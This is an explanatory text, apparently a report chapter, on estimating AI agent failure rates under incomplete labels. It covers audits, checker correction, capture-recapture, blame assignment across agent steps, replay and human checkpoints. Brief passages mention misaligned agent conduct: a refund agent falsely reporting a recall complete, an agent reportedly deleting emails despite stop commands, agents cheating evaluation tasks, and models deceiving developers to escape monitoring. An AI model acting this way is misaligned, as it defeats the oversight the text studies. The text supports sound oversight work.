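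The rule can't detect errors that leave the totals consistent. If the order system counts "returnable" orders as "returned" in every request, the numbers still add up. On six kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues created after finishing their method, the check reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Repairing answers automatically was riskier. A version that recounted the records in a different way gave more correct answers, but it marked 49 wrong repairs as verified.

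Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that compares the figures in an agent's answer with the data its tools returned and recalculates simple totals. A second language model checks for problems such as pointless retries. Together they reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. The checks added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. The monitor helped much less when a tool returned only part of the data, because a total calculated from half a table matches that half. In those cases, fabricated answers fell only from 38% to 32%.

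A check should read records without repeating the action. When Dip and colleagues sent every request twice, the agents repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run. A shop that checked its refunds by sending each request again would refund some customers twice.

A state check also describes only the moment when it runs. The payment provider may list a refund as sent on Tuesday, and the customer's bank may return it on Friday, so the label should stay provisional until the waiting window closes. A correct payment record does not reveal a corrupt success, such as a refund paid before the required warehouse scan. If the order lists an account that the customer has closed, the agent's message, the payment record and the state check will all agree, but the customer will never receive the money.

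## Failures that go unreported, and how to estimate their number

To count unreported failures, someone has to search for failures independently of the reports and then check how many were already on record. US government inspectors have done this for hospitals, where staff can overlook harm to a patient as easily as a shop can overlook a misdirected refund.

### What hospitals missed

For *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), the Office of Inspector General (OIG), the watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), drew a random sample of 770 Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2018. Medicare is the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. Reviewers checked the patients' records in two stages, starting with a screening by nurses, and found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient, such as infections after surgery.

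The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether they had captured each event in any incident-reporting or surveillance system. Hospitals answered for 266 of the events and had captured 94 of them, or 35% (Maxwell, 2025, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*). They had missed 49%. The inspectors couldn't tell for the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The share captured was therefore between 35% and 51%. The hospitals answered in 2023, about five years after the events, which may explain some of the unclear cases.

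An earlier review, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the 2012 figure covers only incident-reporting systems, while the 2025 figure also counts other kinds of surveillance. Many of the events that hospitals captured in the newer study came from medical record reviews (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%).

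Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* lists the reasons that staff gave for the missed events:

| Reason | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm, but a known complication or side effect | 46% |
| Staff found it hard to distinguish from the patient's illness | 20% |
| Recording such events was not standard practice | 16% |
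| The system should have captured it | 8% |
| The harm appeared after the patient had left | 4% |

(Fierce Healthcare gives 18% instead of 16% for the third reason.) Only 8% of the missed events were lapses by the hospital's own standards. In most cases, staff were following a definition of harm that excluded the event. Some hospitals required a report only for serious injury or death. A shop would have the same problem if its staff considered a refund paid in store credit instead of cash a normal inconvenience. They wouldn't log it, even if reminded to report failures.

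Hospitals were also no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. Teaching hospitals missed 62% of their harm events and other hospitals missed 46%, so a ranking based on recorded harm would have made teaching hospitals look safer, relative to the others, than they were.

The comparison with agents is imperfect because the inspectors judged that better care could have prevented only 43% of the harm they found, so many of these events would not count as failures by the hospital.

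### What AI incident databases count

AI has no independent search of this kind to compare reports with. The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, which collects cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Human editors review each submission. Coverage leans toward English-language media and prominent cases.

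A database built from news coverage can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The refund agent alone has 2,080 failures a year, almost six times the number of incidents the database recorded worldwide in 2025, and none of them would make the news. The database also doesn't count successful actions, so a rise in recorded incidents could mean that AI systems fail more often, that more people use them, or that journalists report more of their failures.

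The number of AI incidents counted depends heavily on how people collect them. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages. Its six-month average reached 326 incidents a month in January 2026, about eleven times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025.

Incident counts also depend on what individual editors choose to search for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and then searched older local coverage. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Another of the 148 is a wrongful arrest from June 2021, added about five years later. Only 11 fall into his group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.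 One of these involves an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop.

Companies that run AI systems know about many more failures than journalists do, but they rarely share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, the database's founder, McGregor (2026), blames the law. A plaintiff has to establish harm to win damages, and a company that writes down what its AI did wrong may have to hand over that record in a lawsuit. Many companies instead keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as harm. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability.

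McGregor bases this on years of conversations, not on a measurement, and companies may stay silent for other reasons, such as protecting their reputation. But the incentive he describes applies directly to outcome labels, because a shop that audits its agent and records every failure also produces evidence against itself.

Surveys can't show how many failures go unreported, because an organization that never checks its AI systems can truthfully say it knows of no incidents. In a survey that Stanford HAI conducted with the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organizations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025.

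### Legal duties to report

Laws on AI incidents require reports of only the most serious cases. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or education. They must tell national authorities about serious incidents. The definition, which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, covers malfunctions and other incidents that directly or indirectly lead to:

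- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a provider normally has 15 days to report an incident, but 10 days if someone may have died and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was part of a widespread infringement.

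These duties have been delayed. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The date for high-risk systems built into regulated products is August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duty to report incidents with these systems presumably starts to have practical effect on the same dates.

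California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, as ComplexDiscovery notes. As enacted, it requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a stolen model or by loss of control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if it happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

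A misdirected $80 refund is far below both thresholds. The deadlines also start only when the company learns of the incident, so they don't apply to failures that nobody notices.

Hospitals may fail to report serious harm they know about, even when the law requires it. Of the 94 harm events that hospitals had captured, 15 fell under federal or state reporting rules, and hospitals had reported only five. Two of the unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. Maxwell attributes part of the shortfall to confusion over the reporting criteria. One hospital didn't report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Because the sample includes only 15 events that had to be reported, the true share of such events that hospitals report could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

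### Why waiting doesn't help

If customers eventually reported every failure, a refund with no complaint would look safer every week. With a reporting share $s$ below 1, the improvement stops. Let $p$ be the true failure rate. A share $p(1-s)$ of all actions are failures that nobody will ever report, and a share $1-ps$ never draw a report. The chance that an action is a failure, given that nobody ever complains about it, is therefore

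$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}.$$

For the refund agent, this is $0.04 \times 0.5$ divided by $1 - 0.02$, or 2.0%. Adding the reporting share to Chapelle's model, with its average delay of ten days, gives the chance at each age:

| Time without a complaint | Everyone reports ($s=1$) | Half report ($s=0.5$) | A tenth report ($s=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 7 days | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
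| 30 days | 0.2% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Forever | 0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

The shop can't tell from its complaints which column applies. It would expect 20 complaints per 1,000 actions if the agent failed 2% of the time and everyone reported failures, 4% of the time and half did, or 20% of the time and a tenth did.

The reporting share can also change without anyone noticing. Suppose 25 of the refund agent's 40 weekly failures give customers too little, and customers report 19 of those. The other 15 give customers too much, and customers report only one. Then a new version of the agent gives too little 10 times a week and too much 30 times. If customers behave as before, complaints drop from 20 a week to about 10, although the agent fails as often and loses the shop more money. Conversely, if an easier complaint form raised the reporting share from 50% to 80%, the recorded failure rate would rise from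 2% to 3.2% with no change in the agent.

### Random audits

An audit checks actions chosen at random, so their failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all actions, provided the auditor recognizes every failure in the sample.

The main difficulty is that failures are rare, so small audits are imprecise. If the shop audits 100 of a week's 1,000 actions, it will find about four failures, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%. After four such weeks, with 16 failures in 400 actions, the range narrows to between 2.3% and 6.4%. Even if an audit of 100 actions finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

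If the shop already investigates every complaint, it can halve this work by auditing only actions that are past the waiting window and have drawn no complaint. Among 400 of those it should find about eight failures, or 2%. Applying that rate to the 980 actions a week without a complaint gives about 20 unreported failures, which the shop adds to the 20 that customers reported. This estimate is about as precise as one from 800 ordinary audits, because the shop counts the reported failures directly and estimates only the unreported ones.

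Auditing actions uniformly at random is a poor way to find rare, severe failures. If one refund in 2,000 goes badly wrong, the shop would have to audit about 6,000 refunds for a 95% chance of seeing even one. It can instead audit the actions that could do the most harm at a higher rate, then weight the results to correct for the different rates. Suppose 50 of the week's 1,000 actions involve large sums. The shop audits all 50 and finds six failures, then audits a tenth of the other 950 and finds three. Each of those three represents ten failures, so the estimate is 36 failures, or 3.6%. Dividing the nine failures found by the 145 actions audited would give 6.2%, which is much too high because the shop audited a larger share of the risky actions.

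Audits mislead when the cases aren't chosen at random. Staff who pick the cases themselves may avoid long conversations, where an agent has more chances to go wrong. Auditors also bias the sample if they skip cases with missing records. The shop should draw the sample by computer after the agent has finished its work, so that the agent can't behave differently for audited actions. It should count every case it can't settle as undetermined.

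### Correcting for an imperfect checker

At ten minutes each, 300 audits take a person 50 hours. A language model could check all 1,000 actions for much less money, but it will miss some failures and raise false alarms. If the shop knows how often the model makes each kind of error, it can correct the model's count of failures. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

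The checker's *sensitivity*, $Se$, is the share of failures that it flags. Its *specificity*, $Sp$, is the share of successes that it passes. The share of all actions that it flags is then

$$f = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp),$$

and solving for the failure rate gives

$$p = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Suppose the checker flags 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. It then flags 32 of the 40 failures and 48 of the 960 successes among the refund agent's 1,000 actions, 80 in all. The uncorrected failure rate is therefore 8%. The correction gives $(0.08 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 - 1)$, or 4%. This fixes only the rate, so the shop still doesn't know which 32 of the 80 flagged actions were failures.

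When failures are rare, the estimate depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, and measuring that rate well takes many verified successes. Suppose the shop tests the checker on 200 verified successes and it flags 10. The true false-alarm rate could be between about 2.4% and 9%. With 80 flags per 1,000 actions, the corrected failure rate could be between zero and about 7%. At the upper end of the false-alarm range, the formula gives a negative number because false alarms alone would more than account for the flags. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 verified successes.

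The checker's error rates also have to be the same in the test and in real work. If an update changes the agent's writing style and the checker's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 7%, the estimated failure rate goes from 4% to 6.6%, even though the agent fails no more often than before.

No correction can produce a reliable estimate from a checker that hardly distinguishes failures from successes. Im's language-model judge flagged only about 8% of the failed conversations. The denominator of the formula would be at most 0.08, so the formula would multiply any error in the share of flagged conversations by more than 12.

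### Planting known failures

The shop can measure an evaluator's sensitivity by *seeding*, which means adding records of known failures to the queue that the evaluator checks and counting how many it catches. The AWS design also plants test cases with known answers, but it puts them into live traffic to score the agent rather than the evaluator.

Suppose the shop plants 50 failures and the evaluator catches 30 of them, or 60%. The evaluator also finds 24 real failures in the same week. If it catches real failures at the same rate, the total number of real failures is $24/0.6 = 40$. With only 50 planted cases, the true catch rate could be from 45% to 74%, which puts the total between about 33 and 53.

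The method assumes that planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones, but an employee who invents failures will tend to invent obvious ones, such as a refund of $8,000 for an $80 coat. If the evaluator catches 90% of those, the same 24 real failures give an estimate of only 27. Copies of confirmed past failures with the names and dates changed are more realistic, but they still leave out any kind of failure that nobody has found. The shop should mix in ordinary successes so that the evaluator can't treat every unusual record as a test, and keep all planted cases out of the agent's trust score.

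Seeding can't measure how often customers complain, because the shop would have to misdirect real customers' money. It could have employees place orders under assumed names, but they would know to check their statements.

### Comparing two incomplete lists

*Capture-recapture* can estimate the total number of failures from two incomplete lists. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably included about half of all the fish.

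In one week, customers report 20 of the refund agent's failures. The shop also audits a random 30% of the actions and finds 12 failures, six of which customers had reported. The estimated reporting share is therefore 50%, and the estimated total is $20/0.5 = 40$ failures. In general, with $n_1$ failures on one list, $n_2$ on the other and $m$ on both, the estimated total is $n_1 n_2/m$.

With lists this short, statisticians usually prefer a version named after Douglas Chapman:

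$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{21 \times 13}{7} - 1 = 38.$$

The simple formula gives exactly 40 this week because the overlap happens to equal its average. The overlap varies by chance from week to week, and a small overlap inflates the estimate so much that the average estimate is too high. With no overlap, the formula gives no estimate. Chapman's version gives 38 this week but averages 40 over many weeks.

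One week of lists gives only a rough estimate. If the overlap happens to be four instead of six, Chapman's estimate is 54, and if it's eight, the estimate is 29. The overlap falls between four and eight in about nine weeks out of ten. Ten weeks of lists with the same proportions would narrow the estimate to between roughly 34 and 46 failures a week.

The shop could also have divided the 12 audited failures by 0.3 to get 40, without using the complaints. The complaints are useful when the auditor misses failures. Suppose the auditor recognizes only half of the failures among the audited actions and so finds six, three of which customers also reported. Dividing six by 0.3 gives 20 failures, half the true number, but the simple two-list formula still gives $20 \times 6/3 = 40$. The shop doesn't have to know how often the auditor misses failures, as long as the auditor is no more likely to miss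 the ones customers miss than the ones they report.

That condition often fails. Suppose 10 of the 40 failures are refunds that are slightly too small because the order system holds the wrong tax rate. Customers don't notice, and the auditor misses the errors too because the audit checks each payment against the same order system. Customers report 20 of the other 30 failures, a 30% audit finds nine of those 30, and six are on both lists. The formula gives $20 \times 9/6 = 30$. This estimate leaves out the 10 tax failures, and more complaints and audits of the same kind would not add them. A third list can reveal some links between the sources, but not failures that all three miss.

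The hospital study may have the same weakness. More than half of the events that hospitals captured came from reviews of medical records, and the inspectors also worked from records. Both kinds of record review would have missed harm that nobody wrote down, so hospitals may have reported a smaller share of harmful events than the study found.

The estimate can also be too high. If the shop corrects each failure as soon as the audit finds it, some customers who would have complained no longer need to. If this prevents three complaints, the lists contain 17 and 12 failures with an overlap of three, and Chapman's estimate rises from 38 to about 58. Auditing after the waiting window closes avoids this problem, but customers wait longer for their money. Matching errors also raise the estimate. If complaints carry an order number and audits carry a payment number, and staff fail to match two of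 the six shared cases, the estimate rises from 38 to 54. Mistaken complaints have to be removed from the list before the calculation, since the method counts only real failures.

To find failures that both customers and auditors miss, the shop could ask a random sample of customers who never complained whether they received the right amount. Customers with a problem are more likely to reply, though, which would inflate the estimate. Among 1,000 such customers, about 20 will have had a failed refund or cancellation. If 80% of them reply and only 40% of the others do, 3.9% of the replies will describe a failure, almost twice the true rate of 2.0%. The shop could measure this bias by calling some of the customers who didn't reply. For overpayments, it would do better to compare the payment provider's records with what each customer originally paid, because customers who received too much may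 prefer not to answer.

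## Long tasks: tracing a late failure to one action

A single refund takes an agent only a few steps, so if it goes wrong, there is little doubt about which action to label. It is harder to tell in longer tasks. Suppose the shop recalls a faulty kettle and has two agents refund all 60 buyers. A search agent finds the orders, a refund agent pays the buyers, and together they take 200 steps. Weeks later, ten buyers ask where their money is. The task has failed, but before the shop can update either agent's trust score, it has to decide which of the 200 steps caused the failure. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

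The consequences of an early bad decision, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes, may become visible only many steps later.

### Slips and failures

If each step in a 200-step task has a 99% chance of being faultless, the chance that every step is faultless is $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. The average task contains two slips. But many slips do no harm because the agent repairs them, for example by trying another search term when the first finds nothing. If agents repair nine out of ten slips, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and $0.999^{200}$, or 82%, of tasks succeed.

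Simple labeling rules overcount failures here. If the shop copied each task's verdict onto all its steps, it would label 18% of steps as failures, 180 times the share that did lasting damage. If it labeled every slip a failure, the figure would be 1%, still ten times too high, and an agent that corrects its own slips would get a lower trust score.

### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a stricter test. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace the mistake at step $t$ with a correct step, and leave everything before it unchanged. Call the resulting run $\tau^{(t)}$. The mistake is a *decisive error* if the new run succeeds. When there are several, the earliest counts as the cause:

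$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

In the kettle recall, the problem starts at step 12, when the order system returns 50 orders and a note that there is a second page. At step 13, the search agent passes on the 50 orders as the complete list. At step 40, the refund agent reads in the recall notice that the shop sold 60 kettles, but starts paying the 50 buyers without asking about the difference. At step 200, the refund agent reports that the recall is complete.

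A full answer from the order system, a request for the second page or a question from the refund agent would each have prevented the failure. The false report at step 200 isn't decisive, because ten buyers would still have been unpaid at the end of the run even if the report had been honest. But an honest report would have let the shop pay them weeks earlier, so the shop should still record the false one.

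The step that gets the blame depends on the rule used to choose it. *ReCast* (2026), a method for ranking the steps of a failed run, considers only the agents' own actions and picks the earliest decisive one. Under that rule, the blame falls on the search agent's action at step 13 and not on the refund agent's later slip, although that slip was decisive too. *ReCast* notes that the steps it doesn't pick may still contain errors, so the shop shouldn't label them successes by default.

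*DeFA* (2026) breaks ties by drawing a graph of how errors spread from step to step, then having a language model compare how directly each candidate step explains the failure. In one example, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent used the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count appeared at step 19. *DeFA* attributed the failure to step 16, as the human labelers had.

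The definitions also differ on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps are then done correctly, while *ReCast* lets the system continue on its own. Suppose the refund agent had also sent five refunds to the wrong cards for an unrelated reason, and would do so again. Correcting only the list would leave five buyers unpaid, and correcting only the cards would leave ten. Neither correction would make the task succeed, so under *ReCast*'s definition the task has no decisive error.

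### How well people and models find it

To test whether language models can find decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. The tasks were real-world questions, many of which required searching the web. A program designed most of the teams, and their runs had at most 10 steps. The other runs had 5 to 130 steps and came from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed by hand.

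Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. They marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain and discussed those until everyone agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. The labeling took 84 hours in all, or about 27 minutes per log.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways: the whole log at once, one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or in halves, where it repeatedly chose the half that contained the mistake. These are its results when it didn't know the right answer to the original question:

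| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Whole log at once | 51% | 53% | 14% | 4% |
| One step at a time | 26% | 33% | 15% | 9% |
| Halving | 30% | 36% | 17% | 7% |

On short logs, all three methods named the right step less often than random choice. Giving them the correct answer to the task raised the best result on these logs to 26%. On long logs, GPT-4o named a step within five of the right one 43% of the time when given the whole log at once. On logs of more than 90 steps, it almost never found the exact step.

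Zhang and colleagues found the methods more useful for statistics than for single cases. In the long logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A team could use such totals to decide which agent to repair first. But this is a weak test, since a method that blamed the web-browsing agent every time would also pass it.

GPT-4o is an old model, and specialized methods have since done better. *AgenTracer* (2025) created training data by re-running failed tasks with corrected steps and by planting faults in successful ones. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), AgenTracer's developers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 2,500 failed runs with labeled steps. On Who&When, the trained model beat much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18%. *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*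 (2025) describes AgentDebug, which named the right step 17% more often than the best method it was compared with. When agents tried again using its feedback, their success rates rose by up to 26%.

Even with those gains, a single attribution isn't reliable enough to justify lowering a trust score. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) still describes language-model judges as expensive and sometimes unreliable on long runs, and human step labels as costly and often ambiguous. It proposes learning from failed runs without step labels.

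Whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but the Who&When experts, whose labels are used to test these methods, judged this by reading logs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that someone has to run the alternative to find out.

### Milestones and step-by-step scores

The shop can avoid some of this tracing by labeling parts of a task while the task is still running. A *milestone* is an intermediate result with its own check. For the recall, the number of orders on the list should equal the number of kettles sold. Had the shop run that check after step 13, it would have found that ten orders were missing before the refund agent paid anyone. Ten evenly spaced milestones also narrow the search for an error from 200 steps to about 20.

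Milestone checks take little time to run, but someone has to know in advance what must be true at each point and have data from outside the agents' notes to check it against. The checks miss errors that nobody foresaw. They can also fail good work. For example, a check for a complete list of buyers would fail agents that pay buyers in batches as they find them, because no complete list would exist.

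Where nobody can write such checks, a trained model can score every step. This is called a *process reward model*, while an *outcome reward model* scores only the result. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to math problems. A language model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and a reward model picked the best one. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers.

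Reviewers can usually judge a step in a math solution from the written solution alone, but whether an agent was right to pay 50 buyers depends on information missing from the order system. Labels are also expensive, although *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) produces them automatically. It has a model complete each partial solution several times, then scores the last step of the partial solution by how often the completed solutions are correct.

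*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* treats the step with the lowest score as the decisive error, but that step may be a mistake the agent later corrected. If the refund agent enters a wrong card number at step 70, sees the payment fail and corrects the number, step 70 may well score lower than step 13, which looked normal.

False alarms add up over a long task. Suppose a task of 200 steps contains about two slips, and a scorer catches every slip but also wrongly flags 1% of the sound steps. It will flag about two slips and two sound steps. If the agents repair nine slips out of ten, only about one flag in 20 marks a step that did lasting damage. The shop could use the flags to decide which steps to check, but not as failure labels.

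### Replay from a saved state

*Replay* means restoring the system to the moment before a step, changing that step and letting the agents continue. It comes closest to directly testing whether a step meets the definition of a decisive error. Because a language model's output is partly random, one replay proves little, and a useful test has to compare success rates over many replays.

Suppose the search agent asks for the second page in 80% of replays, and the refund agent notices a short list in 25%. With a complete list, the recall always succeeds. Replays would then give these success rates:

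| Where the replay starts | Replays in which all 60 buyers are paid |
|---|---|
| Before the order system answers, with a complete answer supplied | 100% |
| After the incomplete answer | 85% |
| After the search agent passes on the short list | 25% |
| After the refund agent starts paying without asking | 0% |

The incomplete answer lowered the chance of success by 15 percentage points, the search agent's mistake by 60 and the refund agent's by 25. Those figures divide the blame among all three causes, unlike the rule that assigns all of it to the earliest decisive error. They also show that the search agent made a mistake it usually avoids, whereas the refund agent overlooks short lists three times out of four. The refund agent may therefore need repair more urgently, although it contributed less to this failure.

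*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes an open-source tool that takes this approach. It has the same model choose a step again and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. Running the task forward from step 13 also gives the refund agent another chance at step 40, so a success may be due to step 40 rather than step 13. The tool has a rule for handling this. Its developers validated it on artificial cases with known causes.

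For causes that act together, the tool estimates *Shapley values*, which average the effect of correcting each cause over every possible order of corrections. Correcting any one of the three mistakes in the recall would have prevented the failure, so in each order only the first correction has an effect. Each mistake comes first in two of the six orders and therefore gets a third of the blame. The shares in the table were 15%, 60% and 25% for the same events. Both splits are defensible, so the shop should choose its method before it knows which agent will benefit.

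The main drawback is the number of runs needed. With 100 replays from one saved state, the success rate is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points either way. Testing all 200 steps that precisely would take 20,000 partial runs, about as much work as 10,000 complete ones. Having a model suggest likely causes from the log and replaying only those takes less work. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *DoVer*. Their system turned 18% to 28% of failed runs into successes on two sets of tasks. It confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the suggested causes, leaving the rest undecided.

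Replay also requires a copy of the systems the agent used. The shop can't pay 60 real customers again, so it needs a test version of its order and payment systems, with the data as they were that day. A replay there won't reproduce a fault that occurred only in the live system, such as a web service that briefly returned partial data.

### Human review at checkpoints

A person can review the work at fixed points and stop it if something is wrong. The best place for a checkpoint is just before a step that is hard to undo, which in the recall is the first payment. The reviewer needs enough information to notice a problem. A reviewer who sees 50 correct orders will approve them, but probably wouldn't if they also saw that the shop sold 60 kettles.

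Reviewing takes people's time and makes the agents wait. If the agents need 20 minutes for the recall and the reviewer replies after two hours, most of the task's duration is waiting. Checkpoints also miss whatever goes wrong after the last one. The payments may still fail after an approval, so the approval is only a provisional label.

A correction at a checkpoint is useful evidence of when someone first saw the mistake, but it also changes the outcome. If the reviewer adds the ten missing orders, the recall succeeds, and a shop that recorded only results would credit the search agent with that success. The shop should record the mistake as a near miss and note that a person fixed it.

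### Judging tasks that take hours or days

OpenAI faces this problem with the research tasks it gives its own agents. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company measured success between January and July. An AI agent acting as a classifier judged the tasks that researchers had assigned, and the company estimated how long each would have taken a person. The published success rates cover tasks whose real outcome the company could establish and leave out those where the classifier was uncertain.

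As with the shop's undetermined refunds, leaving these tasks out can distort the rate, because tasks with a clear outcome may also be easier to do. It is simpler to tell whether a program runs than whether an experiment was worth doing.

In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate for tasks of that length by more than half.

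OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents completed without intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents have improved, but the size of the improvement can't be determined from the figures, because researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the November rates shouldn't be compared with those from September. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a single trust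 score would be wrong for both.

Anthropic measures the share of its research and development work that its model Claude *leads*, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and Claude can lead a task without succeeding at it.

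Outside evaluators mostly use prepared tasks with automatic scoring, but these tasks also need checking. When METR (2026) revised its test tasks in January, it increased the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed other tasks, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also from METR, were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

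Sometimes experts can trace a failure in long work quickly. On October 6, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, with machine-checkable versions of many of the proofs. A day later, it withdrew three manuscripts because a single sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Mathematicians write down which results rely on which, so once someone finds an error, they can see what else it affects. Agents could keep a similar record by noting which list each payment came from.

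### Helping people judge work they cannot fully check

A reviewer who can't read all 200 steps may still judge the work well if something points out the likely problems. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write criticisms of summaries. People who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

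McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic model caught more bugs than OpenAI's paid code reviewers. For code with mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms, which is a good reason to keep a person involved when a false alarm would lower an agent's trust score.

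Another approach is *debate*, in which two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the debaters could quote from but the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help.

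Much of that gain probably came from the quotations, which gave the judges evidence they had lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than without help when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. The results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

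These experiments used older models and much shorter tasks, so the gains may differ on a 200-step task. For the kettle recall, a critic would be most useful if it pointed to evidence the reviewer could check. She could verify "the list has 50 orders, and the recall notice gives 60 sales" in a minute, but if the critic only said "the list may be incomplete", she would have to go back to the log.

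## Updating trust and stopping agents when labels are incomplete

Suppose the shop's circuit breaker stops the refund agent when at least 5 of 50 actions are labeled as failures. An update then raises the agent's failure rate from 4% to 20%. Whether the breaker stops the agent depends on how many failures have been labeled so far.

| Situation | True failure rate | Recorded failure rate | Chance that 50 actions trip the breaker |
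|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work, every failure labeled at once | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Breakdown, every failure labeled at once | 20% | 20% | 98% |
| Breakdown, customer reports only, actions a week old | 20% | 5% | 11% |
| Breakdown, customer reports only, latest 50 actions | 20% | 0.2% | Almost none |

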